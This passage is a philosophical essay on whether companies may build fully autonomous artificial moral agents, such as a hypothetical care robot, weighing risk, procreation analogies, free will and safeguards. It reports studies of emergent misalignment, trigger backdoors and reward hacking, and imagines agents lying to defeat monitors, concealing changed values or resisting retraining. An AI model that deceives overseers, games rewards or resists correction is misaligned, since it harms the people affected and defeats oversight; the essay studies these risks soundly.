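- **The risk is limited.** There must be credible limits on the harm, taking into account its likelihood and severity, how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, whether the damage is reversible, and whether small risks could add up.
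- **The risk is justified.** It matters who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress.
- **The assessment is open to revision.** People must be able to reassess the risk as conditions change. Hotter summers, for instance, have made some playground equipment hot enough to burn children.

The first condition handles common-cause failure much better than the average does. Van Lier and colleagues hold that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, so a fleet with a 0.1% chance of total failure could pass the test b > p × h and still be unacceptable. The second condition addresses the difference between what people tolerate and what they have been fairly asked to bear. Van Lier and colleagues note that people may accept a technology only because they lack information or realistic alternatives.

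They also recommend introducing robots in stages, first in organisations where several people can supervise them and only later in private homes. The worked example shows why this could help. Suppose a producer with a single design sells 1,000 agents instead of 100,000. The benefit falls by a factor of 100, but if harm grows with the square of the number that fail, expected harm falls by a factor of 10,000. Dividing all 100,000 agents among 100 independent designs would instead cut expected harm by a factor of about 91 without reducing the benefit, but the evidence on correlated errors suggests that independent designs would be hard to find.

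These conditions would be harder to meet for a full moral agent than for the robots van Lier and colleagues have in mind, which do not set their own final goals. Their approach depends on knowing roughly what a robot can and cannot do, much as people live safely with dogs without being able to predict every bark. But a full moral agent could reconsider the commitments that had made it predictable.

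An agent's abilities are easier to predict than its decisions. MU14 cannot taser Frank without a taser, whatever it thinks about morality. A producer who cannot estimate p can still reduce h by limiting an agent's strength, its tools and its access to other systems. These limits also reduce the benefit, since a robot too weak to hurt a resident is too weak to lift her after a fall.

Several safeguards protect much better than one only if they fail on different occasions. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends examining whether safety techniques share ways of failing, and prioritizing research on those that do not. A producer might rely on moral training, regular interviews with the agent and a monitor that reads its reports. An agent that had rejected morality and decided to hide it could defeat all three by lying. Building the agent without a taser would limit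 the harm it could do even if it lied.

Being open to revising the assessment helps most when failures are gradual and visible. If one robot in a hospital starts neglecting patients, the hospital can investigate and withdraw the rest. But if all the robots conceal their change of mind and then act together, the new assessment will come too late for the people they have already hurt.

The three conditions therefore improve the average-risk answer but narrow what it permits. They might allow a research institute to run a few full moral agents with little physical power, among adult volunteers who understood the risk and would be compensated for any harm. On present evidence, they would not allow a company to sell 100,000 copies of one agent to nursing homes, even if the estimated risk per agent was 1 in 1,000.

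## Is building such an agent like having a child?

Nobody asks prospective parents to meet conditions like these. Suppose a human security guard, instead of MU14, tasers Frank in the doorway. Frank can complain about the guard, and perhaps about the guard's employer, but it would be odd to complain that the guard's parents had a child, even though they knew, as all parents do, that any child may grow up to hurt people.

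Podschwadek remarked that full artificial moral agents would resemble human moral agents fairly well, since both might turn out good or bad. A producer can argue from this resemblance. People are permitted to have children even though any child might become a wrongdoer, and a full artificial moral agent is also a new autonomous being that carries a comparable risk. So producers are permitted to build one unless the two cases differ in a morally relevant way.

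This parity argument doesn't require the producer to show that the benefits outweigh the expected harm, because nobody demands such a calculation from parents. The argument fails if people are wrong to have children, or if parents have a justification that producers lack.

### The harm that people do

David Benatar (2015) argues in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism* that we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of any species that causes vast amounts of harm, and that humans are such a species. A good enough reason can override a presumptive duty, but Benatar thinks we very rarely, if ever, have one in this case.

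The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* sets out Benatar's evidence, which includes hundreds of millions of deaths in mass killings and the slaughter of over 63 billion land animals a year for food. By his low estimate, an average meat eater consumes at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. Benatar assumes only that a new person is likely to cause significant harm, not that every child will grow up to be dangerous.

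Benatar asks us to imagine people breeding a non-human animal as destructive as human beings, and expects that many would condemn the breeders. A producer who promises agents about as reliable as people uncomfortably resembles those breeders. We may condemn the breeders but not parents because we are biased in favour of our own species, in which case the parity argument starts from a false premise. Or something special may justify having children, in which case the producer has to show that it also justifies building machines.

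Some of Benatar's reasoning, however, counts less against creating robots than against having children. A robot eats no meat, so even if it were no kinder than the average person, it would avoid one of the largest harms on Benatar's list. Benatar also refuses to count benefits to future generations, because those people would not exist if everyone obeyed the duty not to have children, but care robots would benefit nursing-home residents who are already alive. Still, Benatar's list also includes mass killings, and artificial agents might go wrong together too.

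Smyth, in *Nothing Personal*, asks why a couple deciding whether to have one child should be guided by the total suffering that humans cause. Their child would add very little to it, and they have reasons of their own, such as the family bonds that a birth creates. Smyth thinks Benatar simply assumes that individuals should do whatever would reduce suffering if everyone else did it too. This is a good reply on behalf of parents, but it would not help a company that sells 100,000 agents, because the total harm from those agents would result from the company's own decision to make them.

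### What justifies the risk of having a child?

Most people reject Benatar's conclusion, so suppose that people may have children. According to Jensen's review of *The Risk of a Lifetime*, the philosopher Rivka Weinberg sees procreation as a risk that parents impose on a child for their own benefit, and permits it on two conditions. First, the parents must want and intend to raise, love and nurture the child. Second, it would not be irrational for the parents to accept the same risk as a condition of their own birth, in exchange for permission to have children at that risk. A high risk of Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease, fails the second condition, but a risk of colour-blindness meets it.

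A company that builds MU14 to stow deliveries fails the condition on motives, however safe MU14 is. The company could reply that babies need love and MU14 may not. This is a fair reply if MU14 is not conscious and nobody can wrong it, because there would then be no danger of giving it a miserable life. But this would show only that Weinberg's conditions do not apply to MU14, not that the company may build it. The conditions are mainly about the risk to the child, and the company must still justify the risk to Frank.

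In *Risk, Responsibility, and Procreative Asymmetries*, Weinberg (2021) argues that people may ordinarily impose risks on one another because they share the same vulnerabilities. Everyone wants both freedom to act and protection from others, as on the roads, and has to accept a balance between the two. Weinberg thinks this does not justify the risks that procreation imposes on the child, who is not vulnerable to anything until the parents create them.

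The same justification does seem to work between parents and their neighbours. Either family's child might one day burgle the other's house, and almost everyone either wants children or will depend on other people's children in old age. Frank has no such relationship with the producer, since he builds no agents and the company's directors may never have to work alongside one. The producer would again have to show that Frank also gains from such agents.

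The producer may also have a safer way to get what it wants. Rulli (2016) holds that the best argument for procreation is people's strong interest in forming a parent-child relationship. She recommends that those who want to avoid procreation's possible harms consider adoption first. Many couples would not regard adoption as a full substitute. But a military facility that needs its deliveries stowed could buy a robot that cannot question its rules and lose little except some flexibility in unusual situations.

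Weinberg's conditions do not specify how much risk is too much. Jensen complains that Weinberg does not explain why, for example, a 25% chance of passing on a disease would be unacceptable when a 5% chance might not be. The ethics of having children therefore offers no ready-made threshold for an acceptable chance that an agent will reject morality.

### Character, childhood and copies

Parents have little control over a child's inborn temperament and must decide to have the child before they can find out what kind of adult it will become. A producer can choose how to train an agent, test it in thousands of simulated situations, and decide not to release it. This counts in the producer's favour to the extent that the training works and the tests are informative. But training can produce aims that nobody chose, as it did in the versions of o3 that learned to aim for whatever their grader would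 reward. More control also leaves the producer with fewer excuses. We don't blame parents for a child's inherited bad temper, but we could blame a company that chose a training method and released the agent despite warning signs.

Children are also weak for a long time. A toddler who hits people does little damage, and adults have years to notice and correct the habit before the child can drive a car or buy a weapon. An artificial agent might be able to send money or control machinery on the day it is deployed.

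Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, argues that children's long dependence on their parents gives them time to become attached. A machine that counted as a person but could look after itself from the start might have little reason to form such a bond or to care what its makers thought. Balistreri suggests letting artificial persons grow up gradually, by transferring their memories into increasingly adult bodies, so that their parents have time to shape their character.

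A producer could restore some of the protection of childhood in this way, but mass production would weaken that protection. Suppose a company raises one agent carefully for 18 years and then makes 100,000 copies. Every copy would remember the same childhood and have any flaw that the teachers missed, so the copies might all fail from the same cause. Siblings, by contrast, often turn out very differently even when they grow up in the same home.

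Even a good upbringing does not remove the risk. Balistreri prefers education to programming because an educated person can still question the values they learned, and even reject them. Regina Rini compares intelligent machines to teenagers, and Balistreri draws a stricter conclusion from the comparison than Rini does: teenagers need guidance, and if we cannot expect to influence machines through education and example, we should not make machines that are persons.

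Societies also have long experience with people who behave badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* notes that parents usually have the right to make decisions for a child only while they meet certain requirements, and discusses when public agencies may or must step in. Schools, neighbours, police and courts also restrain people. Many of these restraints depend on facts about humans, such as their fear of prison and their inability to be in two places at once. An agent that could copy itself, or did not mind confinement, would be harder to restrain.

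Unlike a parent, a producer could keep detailed records of an agent's actions, limit its physical strength, or install an off switch. If the agent is a person, some of these measures may wrong it. The measures count in the producer's favour only if they work and are permissible.

The most serious difficulty for the parity argument is the purpose for which the agent is created. Companies build robots to do work, and Balistreri points out that nobody may treat a person as a slave, even one designed to enjoy serving. Whether it is wrong to create such a being is a separate question. But if the agent is enough like a child for the comparison to justify making it, the company probably may not simply own it and sell its labour. If the company may do so, the agent is unlike a child in this respect, and the permissibility of having children is much weaker support for building it.

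The comparison works best for an unusual kind of producer, such as a couple who build one artificial child because they want to love and raise it. Their motive satisfies Weinberg's condition. Suppose they also give the child a weak body, let it grow up over many years, and do not copy it. If they have good grounds for thinking its character will develop much as other children's do, the risk to their neighbours is fairly similar to the risk from any other child. The parity argument supports this couple, but gives little support to a manufacturer.

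### Why not make free beings who always choose well?

Theologians have long asked why evil exists if God, another creator of free beings, is all-powerful and wholly good. According to the free-will defence, God gave people free will and they sometimes misuse it, but a world with free people is still better than one with automata that always behave well.

J. L. Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, asked why God did not make people who always freely choose the good. He argued that if someone can freely choose well once, there is no contradiction in their always doing so. God therefore had a better option than making either automata or free people who sometimes go wrong. Mackie rejected the reply that freedom requires some wrong choices, because freedom would then be mere randomness, and random choices unconnected with a person's character would have no obvious value.

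Alvin Plantinga, in *The Free Will Defence*, accepts that free people could always do what is right, but denies that God must be able to bring this about. Suppose God creates Smith and leaves him free to keep a wallet he has found. If God makes Smith return it, he does not return it freely, and if God does not interfere, perhaps Smith would freely keep it. God could create someone else instead, but it is possible that every free person God could create would do at least one wrong thing. God could then prevent moral evil only by creating no free people. On the free-will defence, that would be worse than having free people who do more good than evil.

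A producer can't use this reply to argue that occasional wrongdoing is an acceptable consequence of making free agents. Plantinga was answering the charge that belief in God is contradictory, so he needed only a story that could be true, but the producer has to justify an actual risk to Frank. Showing that every free agent does at least one wrong thing would not be enough either, since an agent that tells one lie in its life is very different from one that rejects morality.

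Plantinga's reply also depends on free actions being undetermined, whereas Podschwadek allowed that his agents' reasoning might be determined. If determined agents can be free, we can again ask, as Mackie did, why a creator should not build only agents whose reasoning will always lead them to choose well. An all-knowing creator would know which design to use, but a producer might not. Mackie observed that a mechanic, by choosing a machine's materials and structure, can determine what it will do without foreseeing it.

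Ignorance therefore gives the producer an excuse that God would not have. It excuses the producer for failing to pick out the safe designs, but not for releasing an agent that might be unsafe. Similarly, a cook who can't tell which one of ten mushrooms is poisonous has a good excuse for not choosing the nine safe ones, but should not serve all ten.

A producer's limited power is another reason for caution. The producer might lose control of MU14 and could not bring Frank back to life, whereas an all-powerful creator could stop a free being at any moment or make up for any harm it had done.

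The producer's choice is also much smaller than God's. Plantinga compares a world with free people to a world without them, which would have no moral goodness. The producer's world already has billions of free people, so it will still have plenty of freedom and moral goodness if the company builds MU14 without moral autonomy or does not build it at all.

### Could the value of a free agent justify harming Frank?

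Even if each additional free agent makes the world better, a case from the debate about procreation suggests that this would not justify much harm to other people. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a millionaire drops gold cubes worth $1 million each on a crowded island because he has no other way to deliver them. One cube breaks an islander's arm. She ends up richer, but many people think he wronged her, because she had not consented and he was not saving her from anything worse. By contrast, a rescuer may break a trapped man's arm to pull him from a car that is about to explode.

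Some philosophers reply that it can be permissible to impose a risk for the sake of a pure benefit, as parents do when they push a child to excel at sport. But parents have an authority over their children that a producer does not have over Frank. Frank's complaint is also stronger than the islander's, because the islander got gold along with a broken arm. If MU14 breaks Frank's arm, he gets nothing in return, since the supposed benefit is that the world contains another free agent.

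The producer would have a better case if moral autonomy allowed robots to save people from serious harm, including the people the robots put at risk. That would be closer to the rescue. But the justification would then be the lives saved, and it would disappear if a robot without moral autonomy could save them just as well.

Mackie also asked why God does not leave people free to choose well and step in only when they begin to choose badly. He argued that if God could do this and doesn't, the freedom to choose wrongly must be worth more than the wrong that results, a conclusion that conflicts with what believers say about sin. Similarly, if a producer could safely stop MU14 as it reached for the taser but left it alone out of respect for its freedom, the producer would have to tell Frank that MU14's freedom to hurt him mattered more than his injury.

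## Can moral commitments be protected from revision without ending autonomy?

Stopping MU14 as it reaches for the taser would be a last resort and would work only if someone noticed in time. Podschwadek's second answer is a safeguard that prevents MU14 from ever reconsidering its belief that tasering Frank is wrong. He expected governments to insist on such a safeguard if the risk seemed high.

Podschwadek argued that a fully autonomous agent would need a very complex mind, and that engineers might be unable to restrict its moral reasoning without restricting its reasoning in general. A law requiring them to protect moral commitments from revision would then amount to a ban on fully autonomous agents. If engineers could protect those commitments without limiting the rest of the agent's reasoning, producers could build what Podschwadek called "morally fail-safe agents", which can reconsider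 everything except their moral commitments. He thought this would be ideal for manufacturers, who could obey the law and still sell agents that were autonomous in every other respect.

Podschwadek held that a fail-safe agent would be safe but not praiseworthy, and a good moral agent only in the sense that a sharp knife is a good knife. Frankfurt's examples suggest that an agent whose safeguard is never triggered could still deserve praise. Most producers could accept Podschwadek's view anyway, since a nursing home, for example, does not need its robots to be praiseworthy.

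It is less clear that the agent would be safe. Podschwadek acknowledges that everyday moral rules conflict and leave gaps, and a safeguard that froze the rules would freeze these faults too. In the 1950s, many doctors thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. If a company had built fail-safe care robots on the medical ethics of that time, the robots would still be hiding diagnoses today, however many patients objected. Every robot would make the same mistake, and none could discover it by thinking. The company could correct them, but only after a human had noticed the problem.

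### What would engineers have to fix?

MU14 holds back because it believes that tasering Frank is impermissible (belief B) and that B gives it a reason to hold back (belief C), so the engineers would have to protect both beliefs from revision. Even then, MU14 would need factual beliefs to apply them, such as the belief that the large object in the doorway is a person. If it comes to think the object is a mannequin, it will taser Frank while still holding B and C. Something similar happened in the 2026 incidents, in which models kept the rule against attacking strangers but persuaded themselves that the strangers were simulated.

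The engineers could also protect the belief that anything shaped like Frank is a person, but then MU14 could never learn to recognise a mannequin. Each belief they protect reduces the robot's ability to learn about the world. If they have to protect many, Podschwadek's second outcome becomes his first.

Rosas described a related difficulty for engineers who want to stop an ethical machine from judging human beings. The machine knows how people have dealt with climate change and industrial meat production, and it has moral principles that it applies to its own conduct. Together, these lead to an unfavourable judgement of people. Deleting that judgement would not help if the machine could work it out again, so the engineers would have to interfere with the principles, the facts, or the inference from one to the other. Rosas expected this to cause computational problems as well as moral ones.

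Separation is still possible despite these difficulties. Most parents change their minds about politics, religion and diet over a lifetime without seriously questioning whether their children matter. But this commitment is too general to settle what they should do when two children need different things. A producer might find it easier to protect a general concern for people than a detailed set of rules, but this would leave the agent more to decide.

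### Four constraints and a fourth glass of wine

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) suggests several ways to constrain an agent besides shielding its moral beliefs from reflection. In it, eight writers on machine ethics reply separately to two critics of the field, van Wynsberghe and Robbins. The paper also discusses a useful test case raised by the critics, in which an elderly man asks his care robot for a fourth glass of wine. The robot cannot fully satisfy both its duty to respect his choices and its duty to protect him from harm.

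The first constraint fixes the robot's moral beliefs and leaves it free to learn facts, make plans and pursue its other aims. If the engineers fix only the two duties, the robot has to decide which matters more tonight, and so forms a moral belief that nobody fixed. They would therefore have to fix the ranking as well. If they always rank health first, the robot will refuse wine even to a man with two weeks to live. The philosopher Erica Neely points out that in palliative care the damage to his health would probably not matter, as long as the wine made him feel better.

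Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson favour a more flexible version. Their robot learns a principle for weighing duties from cases on which ethicists agree, and the principle then governs everything it does. If the man's doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, the robot calls her instead of pouring the wine. This should work well when a new case resembles the ones the robot learned from. The Andersons would not let a machine act autonomously where there is no consensus about what is right. They also consider it an advantage that their machines are not full ethical agents, because they do not want machines to be able to act unethically.

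A second approach limits what the robot can do but not what it can think. For example, after the third glass, only a nurse can open the wine cabinet. The cabinet stays shut whether the robot concludes that the man should have his wine, that he should not, or that neither duty gives it any reason to act. Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair that works similarly. It can let an impatient user steer and choose the speed, but it takes back the controls if the user is about to hit someone.

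Engineers can limit a robot's actions without finding its moral beliefs or understanding how they connect to the rest of its mind, which is a great advantage over fixing those beliefs in place. The limits also leave the robot's moral autonomy intact, since it can still accept or reject any rule. But they prevent only the harms that somebody thought of. A robot locked out of a cabinet might talk a nurse into opening it. Limits also can't make a robot fetch help for a man who has fallen, so a robot that had stopped caring could do great harm by doing nothing.

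Poulsen's own proposal, the third constraint, is to give agents "limited moral freedom". They would make moral decisions only in situations their designers had chosen in advance, and never where those decisions might interfere with safety or the agents' main task. Within these limits, a care robot would adapt to each person's values. Poulsen holds that the design should always put wellbeing before pleasure, so the robot would presumably refuse the fourth glass if it endangered the man's health. It might still decide whether he would prefer a blunt refusal or some company and a change of subject.

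Some machines would get no moral freedom. The critics give the example of a breathalyser that can stop a car from starting. A woman who has been drinking may need the car to escape a violent partner, but if the machine lets her drive, she may kill someone. Poulsen would not let a breathalyser weigh these dangers, because its whole purpose is safety.

This is a sensible way to design a machine with a narrow job, but outside the chosen situations the machine has to follow a default or stop. Fabio Fossa, another contributor, observes that a machine that froze whenever it met a moral question would not really be autonomous, and that fewer people would want it. Neely doubts that designers could restrict the situations a general-purpose machine will face. Podschwadek gave MU14 autonomy precisely because its work was so varied. A producer who can list all the relevant situations in advance has little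 need for a full moral agent.

The fourth constraint, from Rosas, would let agents reason freely within morality but not abandon it out of self-interest, as people sometimes do. The robot could pour the wine out of respect for the man's choice or withhold it for the sake of his health. Someone who weighed the duties differently might call either decision unethical, but Rosas regards this as ordinary disagreement about a dilemma. The robot could not, however, refuse to fetch the wine in order to keep charging. Rosas suggests hard-wiring this restriction.

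Rosas's constraint leaves an agent's moral thinking much freer than Poulsen's, but it protects only against self-interest. Neither the care robot that gave up its conflicting rules nor the caretaker that wanted an efficient building acted out of self-interest. To stop them, Rosas would have to prevent agents from abandoning morality for any reason. Engineers would then have to decide which beliefs agents cannot revise, as they do under the first constraint.

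Of the four, only the limits on action would protect Frank no matter what MU14 came to believe. A producer who wanted both safety and moral autonomy would therefore do best to start with those limits, although they would not protect against neglect.

### Is an installed conscience the agent's own?

A producer could give an agent a good character at the start and then leave it alone, instead of fixing its commitments. In Matheson's terms this is weak programming, which determines only the agent's starting character. A morally fail-safe agent is strongly programmed, because its programming suppresses any serious doubt about morality. A weakly programmed MU14 would start out kind, but someone might later argue it out of its kindness. It would remain autonomous because its programming does not guarantee that it stays kind.

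Some philosophers think that even weak programming takes away an agent's responsibility. Matheson suspects that they imagine the agent has a soul, or true self, that the programming suppresses. He argues that the programming has nothing to suppress, because it gave the agent its initial character.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, gives a reason for doubt that does not depend on souls. On this account, an agent does not act autonomously if the causal source of its action is something that another agent did. The causal source is the factor most strongly and reliably connected to the action across different circumstances. Parents are not normally the causal source of what their children do, because chance and evolution determine a child's genes and the parents only pass them on. Designers usually are the causal source of what their machines do, because they would have built a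 machine differently if they had wanted it to do something else.

Gudmunsen concludes that artificial agents are normally not both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. A machine could respond to moral reasons by relying on what people had already judged to be right, but then its moral conduct would come from those people. Declaring that a machine's purpose is to be free would not make it autonomous, since its designers would still have chosen the parts and abilities it acts with. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising exception is an agent that evolves in an artificial environment, where natural selection, rather than a designer, shapes its character.

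If this is right, the producer's position is worse than Podschwadek supposed. Podschwadek describes a producer who starts with an autonomous agent and makes it less autonomous by adding a safeguard. But on Gudmunsen's account, designing the agent to behave well has usually removed its autonomy already. To restore it, the producer would have to give up control over how the agent turns out, and would then know even less about the risk to Frank.

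Gudmunsen's account does leave room for something like a fail-safe agent. People can be responsible in general even if a few of their habits or tastes come from other people. Similarly, an agent that had evolved and then received a narrow safeguard might lack autonomy when it refrained from tasering Frank, but have it in most of what it did. How much autonomy was left would depend on how many of its actions the safeguard controlled, and moral considerations affect much of what a care robot does.

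The weak point in the account is the special role it gives to other agents. In a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, scientists secretly rewrite the values of Beth, an easy-going philosopher, so that she becomes as devoted to work as her colleague Ann. Mele thinks that Beth would be no more autonomous if a freak electrical field had done the same thing. Gudmunsen accepts that she would then be autonomous, because nobody had arranged the change. But it is hard to believe that two robots with identical minds would differ in autonomy because an engineer made one and a lightning strike made the other. They would give Frank's safety the same weight and respond to the same arguments about it. Their origins may affect whether they deserve praise, but do not affect how much danger Frank is in.

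Gudmunsen's later work is more hopeful about design. *Designing responsible agents* (Gudmunsen, 2025) argues that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility, although some theories make such agents much harder to design than others do.

### Can training change one part of a system and leave the rest alone?

Whether engineers could protect an agent's moral commitments from revision is partly an empirical question. The most relevant finding from research on language models is emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from one narrow task to others.

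Jan Betley and colleagues named the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans.

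Two variations help explain the result. In one, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model learned to write the same kind of code but stayed well behaved elsewhere. The harm therefore seems to have spread because of what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. In the other, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request, and its answers to unrelated questions became hostile only when the trigger was present.

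The main result is a problem for attempts to build a fail-safe agent. The training examples contained no moral arguments, yet they changed how the model talked about harming people. A producer who lets an agent keep learning about everything except morality therefore cannot assume that its morals will stay the same. Anthropic's later experiment with a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been trained to cheat for reward supports the same conclusion.

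The trigger experiment shows that some separation is possible, because a single model behaved with hostility when given a cue and still behaved decently without it. But a safeguard would have to separate moral questions from all other questions, and the researchers only separated the two ways of behaving by a cue. Anyone who tested the model without knowing the cue would also have thought it harmless. This evidence doesn't fully answer Podschwadek's question either, because the models changed when someone retrained them, not because they examined their values and gave them up. A reflective agent might notice such a change in itself and resist it, or find reasons to approve of it.

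An experiment published in 2018 shows the opposite danger. Alan Winfield, another contributor to the joint reply, describes how he and Dieter Vanderelst worked with a laboratory robot whose ethical rules took up only a few lines of code. By changing less than one line, they could make the robot competitive or aggressive. Because the rules were separate from the rest of the program, anyone with access could reverse them without disturbing anything else. Winfield warned that hackers could exploit this. A robot that could edit its own software could do the same. A manufacturer could store the rules where nobody can change them, but then nobody could correct a mistake in them.

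The robot was very simple, and Winfield calls such machines only minimally ethical, but it illustrates a choice that the designers of a fail-safe agent would face. Moral commitments stored in one place are easier to shield from the agent's reasoning, but also easier for someone else to reverse. If they are spread through the whole system, as they seem to be in language models, no single edit will reverse them, but other kinds of learning can alter them.

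### Free judgement with a few firm rules

Anthropic has published a design intended to combine reflection with firm limits. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants its general-access Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the document in training, and Claude is its main intended reader.

The document leaves most moral questions to the model's judgement. On the wine, for example, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and also care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, but there is no rule for which should take priority. Askell and colleagues argue that rules often fail to anticipate situations and can do harm when followed rigidly. They prefer rules when mistakes would be very serious, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when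 the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate it.

A few commitments are therefore firm. Claude should never perform certain acts, and it should not undermine legitimate human oversight, for instance by resisting when the right people tell it to stop. Askell and colleagues want the commitment to oversight to hold even if Claude is confident in its own reasoning and oversight seems to conflict with its other values. Their reason is that training is still far from perfect, so any model might have harmful values or mistaken views that people need to be able to find and correct.

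This resembles the second of the four constraints, since Claude may think what it likes about a firm rule as long as it follows it. But here training has to enforce the rule, because there is nothing like the wine cabinet to do so. Askell and colleagues recognise that training Claude to behave one way in a narrow case can also change how it behaves elsewhere. In their example, if Claude were taught always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this is not in the person's interest, it might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. They expect rules to generalise better if the model understands them, so they explain their reasons and hope that Claude will agree.

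Can an agent be autonomous if it has to keep a rule after someone has convinced it that the rule is wrong? A recovering alcoholic may decide never to accept a drink, even on an evening when one drink seems harmless, because she knows her judgement is least reliable then. She exercises her autonomy by keeping to that decision. But she made the rule herself and could reconsider it in a calm hour with her doctor, whereas Claude did not make its rules. If Claude came to share the reasons for them, its position would be more like hers, though it would still have no say in when the rules should end. Anthropic expects to revise the document that contains them, but the decision is the company's.

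The reasons for accepting oversight may also fail in the case that matters most here, that of an agent that has become a moral sceptic. Askell and colleagues argue that a good person in Claude's position would accept human oversight for now, but a moral sceptic would not care what a good person would do. The rule is supposed to hold even then, but it would hold only as a trained habit, without the agreement that was meant to support it. Nobody knows how long such a habit would last in an agent that could examine it. Even current models are not fully reliable. Askell and colleagues say that Claude may not always live up to the document, and in 2026 several of Anthropic's models went beyond the limits of their hacking exercises.

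For a producer, though, protecting oversight is a better choice than protecting a whole moral code. If engineers freeze a mistaken moral rule, the agent will keep applying it without seeing anything wrong. If they protect only the agent's willingness to be stopped and corrected, people can still intervene when it makes moral mistakes or loses its morals altogether, provided they notice the problem and are willing to correct it. Askell and colleagues add that accepting oversight does not mean blind obedience. If MU14 followed the same principles, it could refuse an order to taser Frank, but it could not resist a technician with the proper authority who came to retrain it for refusing.

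## Are there moral objections to constraining such an agent?

Suppose engineers could build a safeguard that kept MU14 from ever doubting that it should leave Frank alone. Frank would be safer, but some philosophers would still object. They might say that a constrained agent is worth less than a free one, that its makers have broken the rules they installed in it, or that the constraint wrongs the agent.

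### What is a praiseworthy machine worth?

Podschwadek compared the goodness of a hard-wired agent to that of a sharp knife, which does its job well but which nobody thanks. He linked praise to attitudes such as gratitude and resentment, which people direct at those they think can assess and change their reasons for acting. On this view, a resident might be glad that a fail-safe robot sat beside her all night, but she would have no reason to be grateful to it.

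This is a real loss for someone who wants a friend, but the resident can still be grateful to her nurses. Podschwadek himself remarked that talk of building praiseworthy agents might be popular in a political campaign, but he doubted that many machine ethicists wanted what it implied. Allen, Varner and Zinser set the goal, but in a passage Rosas quotes from the same paper, they doubt whether engineers should make machines capable of moral failure, even though we tolerate such failures in people. If Podschwadek is right, an agent without that capacity could not be praiseworthy.

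A producer might have a practical reason to want praiseworthy agents. An agent that does the right thing because it cares about the resident should cope better in situations the rules don't cover. For example, it might notice that she has started to choke on her tablets, even if no rule mentions choking. This is a reason to make robots that respond to moral considerations, but not to leave them able to stop. If Frankfurt was right about Jones, a robot with a safeguard that never has to intervene would still respond to those considerations and still deserve praise.

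The abstract of *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* argues that engineers could make a robot morally accountable in Kant's sense only by making immoral behaviour possible for it. It concludes that we cannot morally want this, so we should want only robots that simulate moral behaviour. This is easy to accept about robots, but it is harder to say why the same reasoning would not apply to people, since a human nurse who poisons a patient does as much harm as a robot that does.

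### Would people lose anything if they could not do wrong?

The philosopher John Harris has argued about this for years with Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu in the context of moral enhancement, the attempt to make people morally better, especially with drugs or other biomedical methods.

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, starts from God's line in Milton's *Paradise Lost* that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that someone who knows what is good still has to choose it, and that the choice means nothing if they could not have chosen otherwise: "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He thinks freedom is as precious as life, and perhaps more so. He does not object to moral improvement as such, and recommends teaching children right from wrong, encouraging them to imagine being on the receiving end of what they do, and educating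 people widely. He worries about methods that would make immoral acts impossible instead of giving people reasons to avoid them.

Persson and Savulescu answer with a thought experiment called the God Machine, which they defend in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016). The machine is a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it makes them change their mind or forget the idea without their noticing. It doesn't prevent petty theft or tax cheating, because Persson and Savulescu think interfering with freedom is bad in itself and justified only to prevent a much greater harm. The machine would never act on most people. They would decide everything for their own reasons, as Jones did while Black stood by, and Persson and Savulescu see no reason to praise them any less.

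Pugh (2017) reports in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that Harris replied that this missed his point, which was about liberty and not praiseworthiness. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris imagines that someone has secretly cancelled your passport. You never try to travel, so you never find out, but he thinks you have been harmed because the freedom you were proud of was an illusion. In another of his examples, seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to, and the God Machine replaces the tablets with sugar pills.

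These cases show that a freedom can matter to people who never use it. But they involve freedoms a decent person might want to use, such as travelling or choosing when to die. It is much harder to feel robbed on learning that you could never have tortured a child. Persson and Savulescu quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who tells of a couple's cruelty to their little daughter and asks why anyone should know good and evil "when it costs so much". Pugh observes that prison already takes away people's freedom to commit crimes, and that preventing atrocities also protects the victims' chances of living well. The review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia, who says that we should not exaggerate the value of freedom, because moral behaviour matters a great deal however free it is.

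Harris's argument is weaker still when applied to MU14. The passport case depends on someone losing something they had and cared about, whereas an agent built with its safeguard in place never had the freedom in question. Making it without that freedom might still be wrong, but the passport case does not show this.

Two other complaints about the God Machine apply more directly to a safeguard for robots. Harris points out that such a machine would have to think for itself, and might reach a monstrous conclusion. It might decide, for instance, that sight leads people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born blind. The device that monitors MU14 would raise a smaller version of this problem. It would have to distinguish an attack on Frank from an attempt to drag him out of a fire, and the better its moral judgement, the more its makers would have to worry about that judgement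 instead of MU14's.

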